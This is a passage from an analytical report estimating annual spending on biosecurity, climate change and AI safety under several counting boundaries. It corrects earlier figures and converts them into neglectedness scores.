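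As a check, the researcher estimated all philanthropy for public health and took 1% of it, the share they thought governments give to biosecurity. This gave $1.3 billion, which led them to lower their best guess to about $1 billion. They were about 70% confident that the true figure was between $500 million and $2 billion.

To divide the money by type of work, the researcher assumed that each large funder splits its budget equally among its listed priorities. After a correction in April 2024, the split looked like this:

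| Type of work | Annual philanthropy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid vaccine development | $309 million | 30% |
| Disease surveillance | $205 million | 20% |
| Research on how germs cause disease | $197 million | 19% |
| Treatments | $142 million | 14% |
| Drug-resistant infections | $114 million | 11% |
| GCBR priorities | $38 million | 4% |
| Everything else | $31 million | 3% |

GCBR priorities include screening orders for synthetic DNA, preventing bioterrorism and developing far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that could kill germs in occupied rooms. The researcher added up the biosecurity giving of funders in or near effective altruism, about $43 million before the correction, rather than looking for grants of this kind across all foundations. The row therefore sorts money by who gave it. A Wellcome grant for DNA screening would appear elsewhere in the table, while anything Open Philanthropy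 gave for ordinary public health would appear as GCBR money.

One reader inferred from the estimate that effective altruism supplies more than 80% of philanthropy for GCBRs, and the researcher agreed. This may well be true, because the researcher found almost no such work outside the movement, apart from policy institutes that also receive money from Open Philanthropy. But the 4% figure isn't evidence for it, because that row could include only effective altruist money.

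### What the corrections changed

Without a worldwide count of government spending, the researcher estimated that the United States and Britain spend an average of 1.5% of their health budgets on biosecurity. They rounded this down to 1% because most countries spend less, then applied it to the whole world, which gave $100 billion from governments. Foundations added $1 billion. The remaining $29 billion presumably comes from companies, universities and public-private partnerships, but the researcher did not calculate their spending separately.

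The researcher counted $88.2 billion as one year of American spending, but it was the amount the White House had asked Congress for over five years. This error put the American share of all government money for biosecurity at about 90%. After a reader pointed out the mistake, the researcher switched to $24.3 billion for 2023, a figure from the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, and the share fell to about 25%. They also withdrew the conclusion that American policy was the clearest way to move large sums towards biosecurity.

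The five-year request averaged $17.6 billion a year, and Congress could refuse it. Treating the five-year total as an annual figure lowers a neglectedness score by 1.4 points.

The correction was incomplete. The 1.5% average had included the misread American figure, so the $100 billion total based on it was also too high. The researcher now treats that total as an upper bound and thinks the true one could be half as large or less. Their other assumptions allow a rough replacement. The researcher puts the United States at about a third of government spending worldwide. If other governments gave biosecurity the same share of their budgets, the worldwide total would be three times $24.3 billion, or $73 billion. If those governments spent at half the American rate, as the researcher had assumed, it would be $49 billion. The American share would be a third in the first case and half in the second,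 so the corrected 25% is probably too low.

The check on foundation spending also used the 1% figure, so its agreement with the foundation search is less reassuring than it looked. 80,000 Hours still repeats the $130 billion figure despite the correction, without mentioning that most of it is an upper bound.

The 4% is also defined in two ways. In the researcher's summary, it is effective altruism's share of biosecurity philanthropy, which is about $40 million. In a later passage, it is the movement's share of all biosecurity spending, which would be about $5 billion. The $5 billion can't be right, because it is five times what all foundations together give, but someone who read only the later passage would have no reason to doubt it. Using it would lower the neglectedness score from 6.8 to 2.6.

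Counting both CEPI and the Gates Foundation risks double counting, because CEPI spends grants it receives from the foundation. The researcher couldn't tell how much of CEPI's money came from the foundation, so they assumed complete overlap for the low total and none for the high total. Governments fund CEPI too, so part of its $180 million isn't philanthropy. The effect here is small, since removing CEPI would cut the $1 billion to $820 million and raise the score by less than 0.2. The risk grows when money passes through more organizations. If a government funds CEPI, which pays a company, which hires a university laboratory, adding up all four budgets counts the same dollar four times.

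Another reader found that the researcher had credited each funder's whole budget to every one of its priorities, so Wellcome's money was counted five times, once for each of its priorities. The correction didn't make every estimate more accurate. It lowered the estimate of philanthropic spending on drug-resistant infections from about $140 million a year to $114 million, while an outside source put it at $200–230 million. The corrected split still relied on a guess that funders divide their money equally among their priorities.

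### American budgets since 2019

The United States has no single biodefence budget. In *Budget Reform for Biodefense*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a policy advisory group, urges the White House and Congress to create one. Until they do, outsiders have to add up the total themselves. Regan (2023), *Introducing CSR's new Biodefense Budget Breakdown*, presents the Council on Strategic Risks' attempt to do this for the whole federal budget. According to 80,000 Hours, American biodefence spending rose from about $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. Without adjusting for inflation, this increase lowers the score by 0.4 of a point.

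Most of that money probably has other uses as well. Sell and Watson (2013) found that $5.86 billion of the $6.69 billion civilian biodefence budget for 2014 went to programmes that also served other goals, such as public health and general science. The remaining $835 million, or 12%, was for biodefence alone. If the same share held today, about $3.4 billion of the $27 billion would be for biodefence alone. George argues in *The State of U.S. Biodefense*, written remarks for the same commission, that defending the nation against biological threats isn't a top priority for any of the agencies involved, including the health, agriculture and defence departments.

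Preventing attacks has received an even smaller share. According to FAS's *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*, 2% of more than $36 billion in federal money went to stopping other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons.

The clearest official figures cover medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the emergency planning arm of the US health department, publishes them in its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). Congress gave the department $6.7 billion for countermeasures in 2025, and the White House requested the same amount for 2026. Of the 2025 money, $2.9 billion went to research at the National Institutes of Health, $2.1 billion to late-stage development and $980 million to the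 national stockpile.

The headline figure in the same document is $66.9 billion, which is what the agencies think they need over five years "without regard to competing priorities". If funding stays at the 2026 level, they will receive only half of it, so entering $66.9 billion as annual spending would overstate the real sum tenfold. The figure also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, and it leaves out the Pentagon's countermeasure programmes. In *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, an article from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre (CIDRAP), Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that scattered responsibility makes it hard for the government to set clear priorities.

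Biological spending has many such headlines, partly because agencies plan stockpiles and vaccine programmes over several years:

| Headline sum | What it covers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| $88.2 billion | White House request for five years | $17.6 billion |
| $66.9 billion | Health agencies' estimate of need for 2025–29 | $13.4 billion |
| $50 billion | Modelled cost of stocking respirators for the world's essential workers for 20 years | $2.5 billion |
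| $36 billion | American biodefence money from 2001 to the mid-2000s | $5–6 billion |

Careful budget tables list special requests separately from annual ones. ASPR's *FY 2025 President's Request* lists the agency's $10.54 billion share of a $20 billion special request in its own row, marked "non-add", below the ordinary annual request of $3.8 billion. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights* includes a new line under "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" that would pay for federal salaries and central costs, so a count based on headings could show growth when only the bookkeeping had changed.

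### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has tried twice to shrink these budgets. Its 2025 proposals included ending American funding for Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, and closing the global health centre at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2025). Fierce Biotech's *White House floats 12.5% budget cut for HHS in FY2027* reports that the administration wanted to cut the health department's discretionary budget by 26.2% and that Congress largely refused. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts the CDC's core budget for 2026 at $9.227 billion, a fall of 0.2%.

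For 2027 the White House proposed cutting the department by 12.5%, including $356 million from ASPR. *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a House committee bill that would cut only $44 million from ASPR. The bill would give more to the national stockpile and to Project BioShield, which buys countermeasures, but would cut $237 million from hospital preparedness and $1 billion from the CDC. In *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*, Faust (2026) expected Congress to reject the administration's plan again.

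However, approved budgets are no longer a reliable guide to spending. The administration froze or ended thousands of NIH grants despite Congress's refusal. The headline of CIDRAP's *Advocates, lawmakers call for release of congressionally approved global health funds* suggests the same gap in foreign aid. NIH must also now pay for many multi-year grants in full upfront. Senator Tammy Baldwin said at a hearing on the 2027 budget that this policy added $2.5 billion to such grants in 2025 and left 22% fewer new grants overall, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH director testifies on staff turnover, funding cuts before Senate committee*. A count by award date would therefore assign several years of research to 2025. The same problem arises with the MacArthur Foundation's final nuclear grants.

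Even a 26.2% cut to the full $27 billion would raise the neglectedness score by less than 0.3 points. An annual spending total also doesn't measure the loss of experienced people. At the same hearing, Senator Patty Murray said she had heard that at least eight of the top ten officials at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases were no longer in their roles. The NIH director replied that they had moved to other posts within the agency.

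### How ordinary disease control helps

Preparing for likely outbreaks is one way to prepare for the worst ones. 80,000 Hours cites broad-spectrum vaccines and treatments, which would protect against many possible pandemic germs, whatever their origin. They might also deter attackers, who have less reason to release a disease if they expect the world to withstand it. Surveillance can detect both small and large outbreaks, and a good mask blocks both natural and engineered viruses. Most of Lewis's quality-adjusted total of $1 billion comes from work that doesn't target global catastrophic biological risks but does an unusual amount to reduce them.

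A researcher writing in 2024 thought any attempt to draw a firm line around biosecurity would fail. They imagined a company that traces engineered germs to their makers and overlooks the much larger funding for work on drug-resistant infections, although the two fields share many methods. Spending on those methods in one field would make work in the other cheaper.

How much the line matters also depends on what one values. Scaled to today's population, past pandemics killed an average of about 1.6 million people a year. In a forecasting tournament that 80,000 Hours cites, the groups' median estimates of the chance that a biological catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 were roughly 1–3%. At those odds, a catastrophe that killed exactly a tenth would mean 110,000–330,000 expected deaths a year. Even at 3%, it would have to kill about half of humanity to match the historical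 average. Pandemics have been less frequent since 1945, so that average may overstate the present danger. Still, someone who counts only deaths among people alive this century has little reason to treat pandemic influenza as a distraction. The case for a separate GCBR total depends heavily on the additional harm of losing civilisation and future generations.

### What ordinary disease control misses

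Lewis sets the threshold for a GCBR at roughly a tenth of the human population. He excludes drug-resistant infections because they would kill 100 million people over 35 years in a worst-case model, which is below that threshold, and because humanity lived without antibiotics for most of its past. Other researchers disagree, including Saskia Popescu, who has argued that resistance could make an influenza pandemic much deadlier, since many people who die of influenza die of a bacterial infection that follows it. If Lewis is right, $114 million of the philanthropic total does little to reduce this risk.

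Some American biodefence money is also poorly suited to stopping a pandemic. ASPR estimates a five-year need of $1.4 billion for anthrax and $357 million for botulism. Both could be used as weapons, but neither spreads easily from person to person.

The harder cases are threats that general preparations would not stop. Health systems mostly notice a new disease when people fall ill, so they could miss a "stealth" germ that spread for years before causing symptoms, as HIV can. Vaccines and drugs work against particular germs, and someone could design a new germ to evade them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Nobody can make them yet, but 80,000 Hours thinks it could become possible in less than a decade.

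Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects the best defences against engineered pandemics to come from physics and engineering, because an attacker who understands biology can find ways around biological defences. Physical barriers and air cleaning don't depend on identifying the germ. Yet philanthropists spend only about $4.4 million a year on protective equipment, according to the 2024 estimate, while a global stock of reusable respirators would cost $2.5 billion a year. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, a policy proposal, argues that needless limits stop the countermeasure agencies from funding non-pharmaceutical technologies that would work against any germ.

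Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* applies the group's argument about nuclear war to pandemics: the worst ones would do disproportionate harm and attract disproportionately little attention. A former American official overstated the case in telling the nonprofit's researchers that work in this area would get no funding without philanthropists, since the 2026 federal budget includes money for a system to detect biological threats. SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new germs in wastewater and nasal swabs, believes the system could provide reliable early warning across the country if the government sets it up well. The 2024 researcher also guessed that most money aimed specifically at global catastrophic biological risks comes from governments, especially the American one, but gave no figure.

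Because of these gaps, a broad total overstates protection against some threats more than others. General surveillance and vaccine money should count for a good deal against a fast-moving engineered influenza, less against a stealth germ and very little against mirror bacteria. Nobody has published weights for the different threats, and a single discount on the whole total doesn't show which ones the money helps against.

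### Biological totals under the four boundaries

The dedicated total for biological risk is the hardest of the four to define. Counting only budgets explicitly aimed at preventing civilisational collapse would exclude almost all government spending, while counting the full $27 billion would include many programmes with mixed purposes. The nuclear count included every listed budget meant to reduce nuclear danger, including work against terrorism. Counting biological risk the same way gives $7.7 billion, made up of $6.7 billion for American countermeasures and $1 billion of philanthropy. If the United States provides between a third and a half of the world's government funding in this field, as the corrected 2024 figures suggest, other countries would raise the total to $14–21 billion.

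| Boundary | Annual total | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted philanthropy | About $40 million | 6.8 | Low to moderate. Sorts grants by funder, and includes some work on AI-enabled misuse that an AI count could also claim. |
| All philanthropy | $1 billion, with a range of $500 million to $2 billion | 4.0, or 4.6 to 3.4 | Moderate. Mostly uses data from after 2020 and may count some of CEPI's money twice. |
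| Dedicated total | $7.7 billion, or $14–21 billion with guesses for other countries | 2.2, or 1.7 to 1.4 | Moderate for the American budgets, low for the world. Includes some chemical and radiological work. |
| Broad total | $50–75 billion, compared with the published $130 billion | 0.6 to 0.2, or −0.2 | Low. Depends on one American figure and a guess about everyone else, and leaves out company spending. |

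The philanthropic figures are the most likely to have changed. The 2024 researcher warned that they describe the years just after COVID-19, when many foundations had expanded their work. In 2023, Founders Pledge had already found pandemic fatigue among traditional funders.

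## Whether clean-energy investment counts as climate spending

Climate spending raises the same question as public health budgets but involves far more money. Most of the money in the usual totals pays for power stations, cars and buildings, which people would want even if the climate were stable. Published figures range from a few hundred million dollars a year for American climate philanthropy around 2013 to more than $2 trillion for low-carbon investment worldwide.

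### What the two trillion dollars buys

The largest figures come from the Climate Policy Initiative, the research group behind the $463 billion total for 2015–16. Its newest edition, *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), puts the total for 2024 at $2.008 trillion. Energy systems received $954 billion, transport $497 billion and buildings $364 billion, together 90% of the total. Adaptation to a warmer climate received $64 billion, and another $36 billion went to projects that both support adaptation and cut emissions.

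Private payers supplied roughly three-fifths of the money. Commercial banks and similar institutions provided $572 billion, households $333 billion and other companies $327 billion. Among public payers, state-owned banks and companies provided $329 billion, development banks $280 billion and governments $140 billion. Philanthropy is grouped with pension funds and export credit agencies in a residual category that totals $24 billion.

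Very little of the total resembles a grant:

| Form of the money | Sum in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial loans and bonds | $708 billion | 35% |
| Equity from companies and investors | $481 billion | 24% |
| Household purchases | $332 billion | 17% |
| Public loans on ordinary terms | $296 billion | 15% |
| Grants | $134 billion | 7% |
| Public loans on generous terms | $51 billion | 3% |
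| Unknown | $6 billion | Under 1% |

Most of the household money went to electric cars ($111 billion) and small solar systems ($87 billion). An electric car's full price counts as global climate finance, even if the family chose it because it was cheap to run.

India's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*, a submission to the United Nations committee that reviews climate finance, objects to the headline total as a "market-wide investment-tracking exercise" and points out that about 85% of the money never crossed a border. India prefers a figure of $58.7 billion, the sum that advanced economies sent to developing ones as grants, cheap loans and equity. That figure is the relevant one for judging whether rich countries have kept their treaty promises, but it is a poor measure of how neglected climate change is, because avoiding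 a tonne of carbon dioxide does as much good when China pays for it as when a foreign donor does.

### What the method leaves out

Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025), the methodology document for the previous edition, sets out the rules, which the group revises only at the edges from year to year. It counts public and private money, debt and equity, and spending at home and abroad. It records commitments, so a loan counts in full in the year the parties sign it. Several kinds of spending stay out of the total:

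- Nuclear power, because its risks and benefits remain in dispute.
- Power lines, unless they connect explicitly to a renewable plant.
- Plug-in hybrid cars, and almost all carbon capture.
- Research on new technologies and factories that make them, because buyers later pay for both through the price of the product.
- Feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for renewable electricity and so repay the cost of building the plant.
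- Guarantees and insurance, which may never lead to a payment, and sales of existing assets.

Each rule makes sense for measuring investment without counting a dollar twice, though two of them cause problems for a count of climate effort. A company recovers its research costs when it sells solar panels, but a university laboratory that runs on public grants does not, so the total misses some publicly funded research. Feed-in tariffs are among the clearest cases of governments paying extra to lower emissions, but the Climate Policy Initiative leaves them out and counts the solar farm, which a private owner expects to profit from.

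### From $463 billion to $2 trillion

Alongside its $640 billion figure, the current 80,000 Hours profile cites a Climate Policy Initiative count of over $600 billion for 2020. The group has since revised its figure for that year twice. Abraham and colleagues published the old and new series side by side:

| Year | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $900 billion | $1,000 billion |
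| 2020 | $945 billion | $1,021 billion |
| 2021 | $1,242 billion | $1,330 billion |
| 2022 | $1,651 billion | $1,627 billion |
| 2023 | $1,903 billion | $1,891 billion |
| 2024 | Not covered | $2,008 billion |

Climate spending, counted by a consistent method, roughly doubled from $1,021 billion in 2020 to $2,008 billion in 2024. Comparing the 2024 figure with the earlier count of $640 billion for 2020 would wrongly suggest that spending tripled, because the rise from $640 billion to $1,021 billion is a recount with wider coverage and better data. The recount lowers the neglectedness score by 0.4 points and the real growth lowers it by another 0.6, taking the profile's score from −1.6 to −2.6. Comparisons with 2015–16 are even less reliable, because nobody has recounted those years under the new rules.

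Growth slowed from 30% in 2021 to 6% in 2024, and the preliminary estimate for 2025 is $2.06 trillion, a rise of about 2.5%. That estimate is uncertain because only five of the 22 datasets had complete figures for the year, and those five usually supply about a fifth of the total.

Falling prices also make the series harder to interpret. The cost of solar electricity fell by around 90% between 2010 and 2024, and that of onshore wind by 70%. A dollar bought far more clean power in 2024 than in 2010, so the rate of construction could have risen even if total spending stayed flat.

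### A second count with nearly the same total

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, runs a separate count of energy investment. For 2024 its total without fossil fuels was $2.031 trillion, about 1% above the Climate Policy Initiative's. The agreement is largely luck, as the main differences between the two counts show:

| Item, 2024 | Climate Policy Initiative | IEA |
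|---|---|---|
| Renewable power | $899 billion | $760 billion |
| Electricity grids | $1 billion | $388 billion |
| Nuclear and other clean power | Left out | $72 billion |
| Transport | $492 billion | $312 billion |
| Efficiency in buildings and industry | $386 billion | $418 billion |
| Adaptation and dual-purpose projects | $100 billion | Left out |

The IEA tracks capital spending, while the Climate Policy Initiative tracks commitments. Transport matters most to the comparison. The IEA counts only the extra cost of an efficient vehicle over an ordinary one, whereas the Climate Policy Initiative counts the full cost and adds railways and other public transport. The Climate Policy Initiative provisionally estimates that $121 billion of 2024 grid spending was climate-relevant, with another $102 billion for metro lines and $17–25 billion for household adaptation. Adding all three would bring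 its total to about $2.25 trillion.

IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) projects $3.4 trillion of energy investment this year, including $2.2 trillion for clean energy. The $2.2 trillion includes grids, storage and nuclear power, according to IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans*, the agency's announcement of the report. It also includes efficiency, but that estimate is less firm than the rest. IEA's *Tracking energy investment*, a note on method, describes it as "not definitive" because analysts could calculate it in several ways.

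### Full cost and extra cost

Suppose a power company needs a new source of electricity. A gas plant would cost $40 million to build and, in today's money, $60 million to fuel and run over its life. A solar farm with batteries would supply the same electricity for $105 million to build and $5 million to run. Over their lifetimes the gas plant costs $100 million and the solar farm $110 million. If the company builds the solar farm, there are three defensible answers to the question of how much it spent on the climate:

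| Measure | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Full investment | Cost of building the solar farm | $105 million |
| Extra investment | $105 million minus $40 million | $65 million |
| Extra lifetime cost | $110 million minus $100 million | $10 million |

The Climate Policy Initiative would record $105 million. But the company gave up only $10 million to lower emissions, and a government grant of that size could have led it to choose solar. The two amounts differ by two points on the neglectedness scale.

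If cheaper panels and batteries cut the cost of building the solar farm to $90 million, its lifetime cost drops to $95 million, $5 million less than gas. The company will choose solar without any help and the extra cost of solar is negative, yet climate finance still rises by $90 million. This is now common. Abraham and colleagues report that most new large renewable plants are cheaper than new fossil-fuel ones, measured by the average cost of electricity over a plant's life. That measure leaves out some of the costs of supplying power when the sun isn't shining, so the true extra cost is probably higher than it suggests. Nobody has published an estimate of the extra cost of the whole $2 trillion.

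The Climate Policy Initiative uses both methods. It counts the full cost of solar farms and cars, but for energy efficiency in buildings and industry it counts the extra cost of new equipment and the full cost of refurbishments. For a certified green building, it estimates the price premium over a conventional building and counts only the part that pays for saving energy. Estimates of what the world ought to spend have the same problem. In *From headline trillions to actual millions*, a review of finance needs in developing countries, Metayer, Arvis and Postic (2025) found that estimates differ by orders of magnitude depending on whether they reflect total or extra costs. Some reports combine the two without distinguishing them.

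For a donor, extra cost is usually the better denominator. In the first version of the example, $1 million of grants closes a tenth of the $10 million gap and so buys a tenth of the solar farm's avoided emissions. If an estimator divides the farm's benefit by its full cost of $105 million, the same grant seems to buy less than a hundredth of them, which makes it look about ten times worse than it is. In the second version, the farm goes ahead anyway, so a grant towards it achieves nothing, but the full-cost calculation still credits the grant with some benefit.

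Development banks try to exploit this difference. In an analysis of more than 70 deals in developing countries that Abraham and colleagues cite, each dollar of early, risk-absorbing equity was associated with about $30 of total project investment. All $30 counts as climate finance, but it is uncertain how much of it would have been invested without the first dollar. That dollar was an excellent use of public money if little of the rest would have come anyway, and a subsidy to other investors if most of it would have.

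Motives are hard to separate even where there is an extra cost. According to an IEA summary of recent investment trends, cutting emissions is often not the main reason people invest in mature clean technologies. American support for them partly reflected a wish to challenge China's position in supply chains. This year the conflict in the Middle East has pushed importing countries towards domestic energy sources, including renewables, nuclear power and, in some cases, coal. Much of the investment would therefore continue if concern about the climate faded, and it will go where returns are good. Energy, transport and buildings receive nearly 95% of the money for cutting emissions. Industry, farming and waste get small and unsteady amounts, which a donor who looks only at the $2 trillion could miss.

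### Grants, budgets and research

80,000 Hours puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $5–10 billion a year, at most 0.5% of the $2 trillion. In the same paragraph of its profile, it puts spending by foundations at several hundred million dollars. The smaller number comes from a 2013 Open Philanthropy review that covered only American giving to cut emissions. Using $300 million would give a neglectedness score of 5.0, compared with 2.0–2.6 for $5–10 billion.

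Government budgets are a middle case. The American federal budget for 2021 included about $23 billion for climate change, and Britain spent about £4 billion in 2021–22. For the world, the best stand-in for spending with a climate purpose is the $185 billion of grants and below-market loans in the Climate Policy Initiative's 2024 count, because the donor or lender accepts a loss on it. The test is rough, since a government may subsidise batteries to win an export market, and a company may pay more for clean power without any subsidy. Counting by who pays instead gives $140 billion from governments and their agencies. Adding the two sums would count much of the money twice.

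Neither sum includes a proper figure for public research, because the Climate Policy Initiative leaves research out. If governments spent $50 billion a year on it, the $185 billion would become $235 billion and the score would fall by only 0.2. Research matters more to donors than this small change suggests. 80,000 Hours considers developing low-emission technology one of the most promising ways to work on climate change, especially where few others are trying. For example, cars emit only about four times as much as cement production, but electric cars get much more than four times as much attention as low-emission cement.

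Work on extreme warming is a much smaller field, and most climate research has not focused on it. According to 80,000 Hours, it happens mainly in universities, with money from general science funders such as the US National Science Foundation. The charity also names two specialist groups, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, but gives no total. Open questions include how much methane warmer oceans would release from ice under the seabed, and how warming would interact with the danger of war. Another is whether the clouds that shade large parts of the oceans could break up. One study suggested this could happen at a carbon dioxide concentration of about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, and would add 8°C of warming, but many scientists think its model is too simple.

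Some climate spending does not belong in a count of risk reduction. 80,000 Hours advises against work that could advance solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, because it thinks the technology may be more dangerous than the warming. On that view, money for it counts as spending that increases risk.

### Whether emission cuts count against extreme warming

The eventual warming from emissions depends roughly on the total carbon people release, so an ordinary solar farm addresses the same cause of extreme warming as measures aimed specifically at preventing catastrophe. Research doesn't itself lower the concentration of carbon dioxide. If only research spending counted, extreme warming would be one of the most neglected problems in this comparison.

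Emission cuts reduce the chance of extreme outcomes disproportionately, as the 2016 profile noted, because small shifts in the middle of a range have large effects on its edge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the most likely path leads to about 3°C of warming, with a two-thirds chance of ending up between 2.2°C and 4.0°C. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, there is about a 1.0% chance of more than 6°C. If the world emits 10% less and warming falls in proportion, the middle estimate drops to 2.7°C and the chance of passing 6°C drops to about 0.4%, a reduction of about three-fifths.

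The case for counting ordinary spending is stronger for climate than for nuclear or biological risk. A flu vaccine does very little against mirror bacteria, but a tonne of avoided carbon dioxide counts the same whether warming turns out mild or extreme. Leaving the $2 trillion out of a count of effort against extreme warming would omit most of what reduces it.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that emissions fall by 10% in every possible future. Extreme warming is most likely if governments reverse their policies and burn fossil fuels even where these cost more than renewables. An extra wind farm in a country with firm climate laws does little to prevent that. Cheaper clean technology would help more because it raises the cost of returning to fossil fuels, though a determined government could still burn coal at any cost. A dollar of typical climate finance may therefore reduce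 extreme risk by less than the arithmetic above implies, but nobody has estimated how much less.

Studies of cloud break-up can still be good value for money while the world builds thousands of solar farms, because governments would learn from the studies how much danger remains, which they can't learn from building solar farms.

Climate change may do its worst damage indirectly. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that it directly causes human extinction at less than one in a million, and guesses that its indirect contribution to extinction risk, mainly through war between great powers, is something like one in 10,000. Emission cuts and diplomacy both reduce this indirect risk, but no climate spending total includes diplomacy.

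### Climate totals under the four boundaries

| Boundary | Annual total | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted philanthropy | No published count. At least $1 million under 80,000 Hours' rule for unsearched problems | 10 or less, and 8 if the sum is $10 million | Very low. Much of the known research money comes from governments. |
| All philanthropy | $5–10 billion | 2.6 to 2.0 | Low to moderate. A single range that 80,000 Hours gives without a breakdown. |
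| Dedicated total | $140–185 billion | −0.3 to −0.5 | Low. Uses government payers, or grants and generous loans, as a stand-in for purpose, and omits research. |
| Broad total | $2.0–2.25 trillion at full cost | −2.6 to −2.7 | Moderate for the investment, low as a measure of climate effort. |

Extra-cost accounting would change the broad total most. If the extra cost were a tenth of the full cost, as in the first solar example, the $2 trillion would fall to $200 billion and the score would rise to −0.6, about the same as the dedicated total's score. The 2016 discount was also tenfold, although 80,000 Hours used a different argument for it.

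*Global Energy Investment 2026*, an account of the IEA report by the trade site GreentechLead, puts this year's investment in oil, gas and coal at $1.2 trillion. Williams (2026) reports in *Fossil fuel spending to hit decade high as renewables growth falls* that this would be the highest level in a decade. Coal accounts for $180 billion, the most since 2012, as Asian countries keep coal plants running for longer because of the war in Iran.

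Fossil fuel investment is the plainest example of hazard spending among the four risks, but not all of the $1.2 trillion adds new danger. The IEA includes investment that replaces supply lost as old wells run down, and a gas plant that displaces a coal plant can even lower emissions. A dollar spent on a solar farm doesn't cancel a dollar spent on a coal mine, so subtracting the $1.2 trillion from the clean-energy total would also be a mistake.

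80,000 Hours cites a calculation that compared $426.7 billion of fossil fuel subsidies with $79.6 billion raised by carbon prices. Divided by the 33.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that the world's energy use emitted in 2018, the difference amounts to a net subsidy of $10.49 per tonne.

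## Whether safety work inside AI companies counts as AI safety spending

AI companies pay for safety research while building the systems that create the danger. Much of their safety work would make commercial sense even if nobody feared a catastrophe, just as many solar farms would without climate change. Counts of AI safety spending that exclude this work come to a few hundred million dollars a year, while counts that include it can reach several billion. Most published comparisons use a single figure of about $50 million for 2020 and do not address whether to include company safety work.

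### The $50 million figure

Benjamin Hilton used the figure in the summary of his 2022 AI profile for 80,000 Hours, writing that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, while billions were spent on making AI more capable. He doesn't say there who spent the money, so readers could easily mistake the $50 million for a world total. Elsewhere, 80,000 Hours describes it as philanthropic spending, which excludes spending by companies and governments.

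Hilton also counted people narrowly. He estimated that about 300 people worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, with a 90% range of about 100 to 1,500. He left out people still training for the field and his own time writing the profile. He also excluded work on other AI harms because he thought much of it had little bearing on existential risk, whereas he thought a lot of biosecurity policy work helps against both ordinary and civilisation-ending pandemics. If he is right, a narrow count of AI money and a broad count of biosecurity money could both be fair. But Leech's essay on academic research argues that ordinary AI safety work does carry over to existential risk.

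The field has grown a great deal since then. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100 people in the field, but the charity thinks this may be too low because the analysis covered only organisations that call their work AI safety. It now estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though some of them focus on dangers other than power-seeking AI. Its career guide still gives a figure of around 1,000 for alignment and control, and says that for many other AI risks the number is in the tens.

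On the charity's staff scale, 300 people score 7.0, 1,100 score 5.9 and 3,000 score 5.0. The score for 300 people is close to the 6.6 that $50 million scores on the money scale. The two scales agree less well than they used to, because computing power is now a large part of the cost of AI safety research.

### Grants in 2025 and 2026

The main funders' published grants, announcements and plans add up to about $540 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. The 2025 total is eleven times the 2020 figure, and that increase alone lowers the neglectedness score by two points.

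| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Expected giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | First-half grants, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Estimated share of a $1 billion plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Plan stated in a job advertisement |
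| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of an announced range of $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
| Five smaller funders | $6 million | $43 million | Mostly plans and part-year totals |
| Total | $541 million | $1,793 million | |

The 2025 column mostly records grants that funders have made. Coefficient Giving's entry covers 226 public grants from two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. It omits any unpublished grants and may include a few that have little to do with AI. Two of the five smaller funders have no figure for 2025. Some money also appears twice, because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants.

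By mid-2026, much less money had reached recipients than the 2026 column shows. Longview's published total had risen by $177 million since December, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants, and Manifund, an online grantmaking platform, had moved about $3 million. These add up to $310 million, plus an unknown sum from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving gave around $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so spending that much on AI safety alone in 2026 would be a very large change.

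The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has an "AI resilience" programme that covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. A grant to make DNA screening more robust could therefore be counted in the AI total, the biological total or both. The foundation's plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes is easy to mistake for an AI safety budget, and that mistake would add $750 million to the 2026 column.

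None of these funders specialises in AI ethics, and the table leaves out foundations that pay for work on bias, privacy or jobs, so it covers only part of the philanthropy for AI risks.

### Money that donors may give later

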